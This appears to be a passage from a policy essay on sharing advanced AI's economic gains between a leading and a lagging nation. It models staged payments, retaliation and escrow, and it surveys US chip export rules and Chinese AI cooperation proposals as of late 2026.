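If the leader stopped paying in stage 1, it would suffer 10 units of retaliation and miss nine further closures worth 54. By stage 10 no further closures remain, but the harm from retaliation would still exceed the last payment, so the leader pays. The deal needs at least five equal stages, because with four the last payment would be 10, the same as the harm from retaliation, and the leader would lose nothing by keeping it.

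Now suppose that in stage 6, after the laggard has closed another tenth of its projects, the leader's AI finds a way to block nearly all retaliation. The leader also gets so far ahead that it no longer worries about the laggard's remaining projects. If the leader stops paying, it keeps 20 units and loses 1. The laggard has closed 60% of its projects and received half of the promised assets. Dividing the deal into a hundred stages would not have helped, because the leader would still weigh everything it had left to pay against a loss of 1.

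A slower shift would be less dangerous. If the laggard saw its power to retaliate fall from 10 to 8 and then 6, it could demand faster delivery or stop closing projects while it could still retaliate. It could also make its own steps reversible. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that China might at first halt its AI programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke the agreement. But restarting would achieve little if the leader had extended its lead by several years in the meantime.

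The essay also proposes escrow, in which each side places valuable assets with a third party and loses them if it breaks the deal. In the example, if the leader had put 25 units in escrow at the start and stopped sharing after its jump in power, it would lose 26 units and save 20. But a leader strong enough to ignore nuclear retaliation might force the third party to return the assets, unless the laggard already held them.

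*Sharing the AI Windfall* acknowledges that treaties, inspections and a good reputation may all stop working if advanced AI lets the leading state break almost any agreement with few consequences. Other governments might refuse to make deals as soon as they believed this was coming, even if they were wrong. The leader would therefore need to hand over most of the assets before such AI looked close. At that point, it would also be least certain that it needed to hand them over.

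### Where policy stands in late 2026

American policy towards China combines limited sales with tighter controls, and it has changed direction several times. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began considering each application on its merits, according to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters must show that the computing power they send will not exceed half of what goes to American customers, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

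This kind of cap on chip exports lets a rival gain while preserving an American lead, but it gives China no guarantee. Chinese companies have to buy the chips, and Washington can refuse the next licence.

Later rules closed other routes. On 31 May BIS confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also need licences for advanced chips, wherever they operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A rule in effect since 19 November covers computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre if they know it will provide more computing power than roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips to companies headquartered in China or other countries under American arms embargoes.

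Data centres that already provide such services have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for many chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials fear that buyers will pass chips on, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) said the rule aims to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using computers in third countries.

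Rented computing power is among the easiest benefits to monitor and withdraw, so it would be a natural first thing for a cautious leader to share, but the November rule restricts it. A Chinese official might also conclude from the year's changes that access to American technology can expand in January and shrink by November, which would make any promise of a lasting share harder to believe.

China presents itself as a supporter of wider sharing. According to Dennis and colleagues, its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative makes "shared benefits" one of three basic principles and includes help with AI infrastructure and services for poorer countries. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, which Beijing hoped to base in Shanghai. The United States has also made offers to developing countries, including a 2024 partnership that pledged $100 million for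 training and access to AI. Dennis and colleagues think both governments can use such programmes to win support against each other.

None of these policies offers a nuclear-armed rival a guaranteed share of AI's gains. The American rules set terms for commercial sales, and the Chinese proposals mainly target developing countries. Dennis and colleagues expect sharing to be most contentious when AI is most strategically important, so a government that waited until a crisis to offer a share would probably face the strongest opposition at home.
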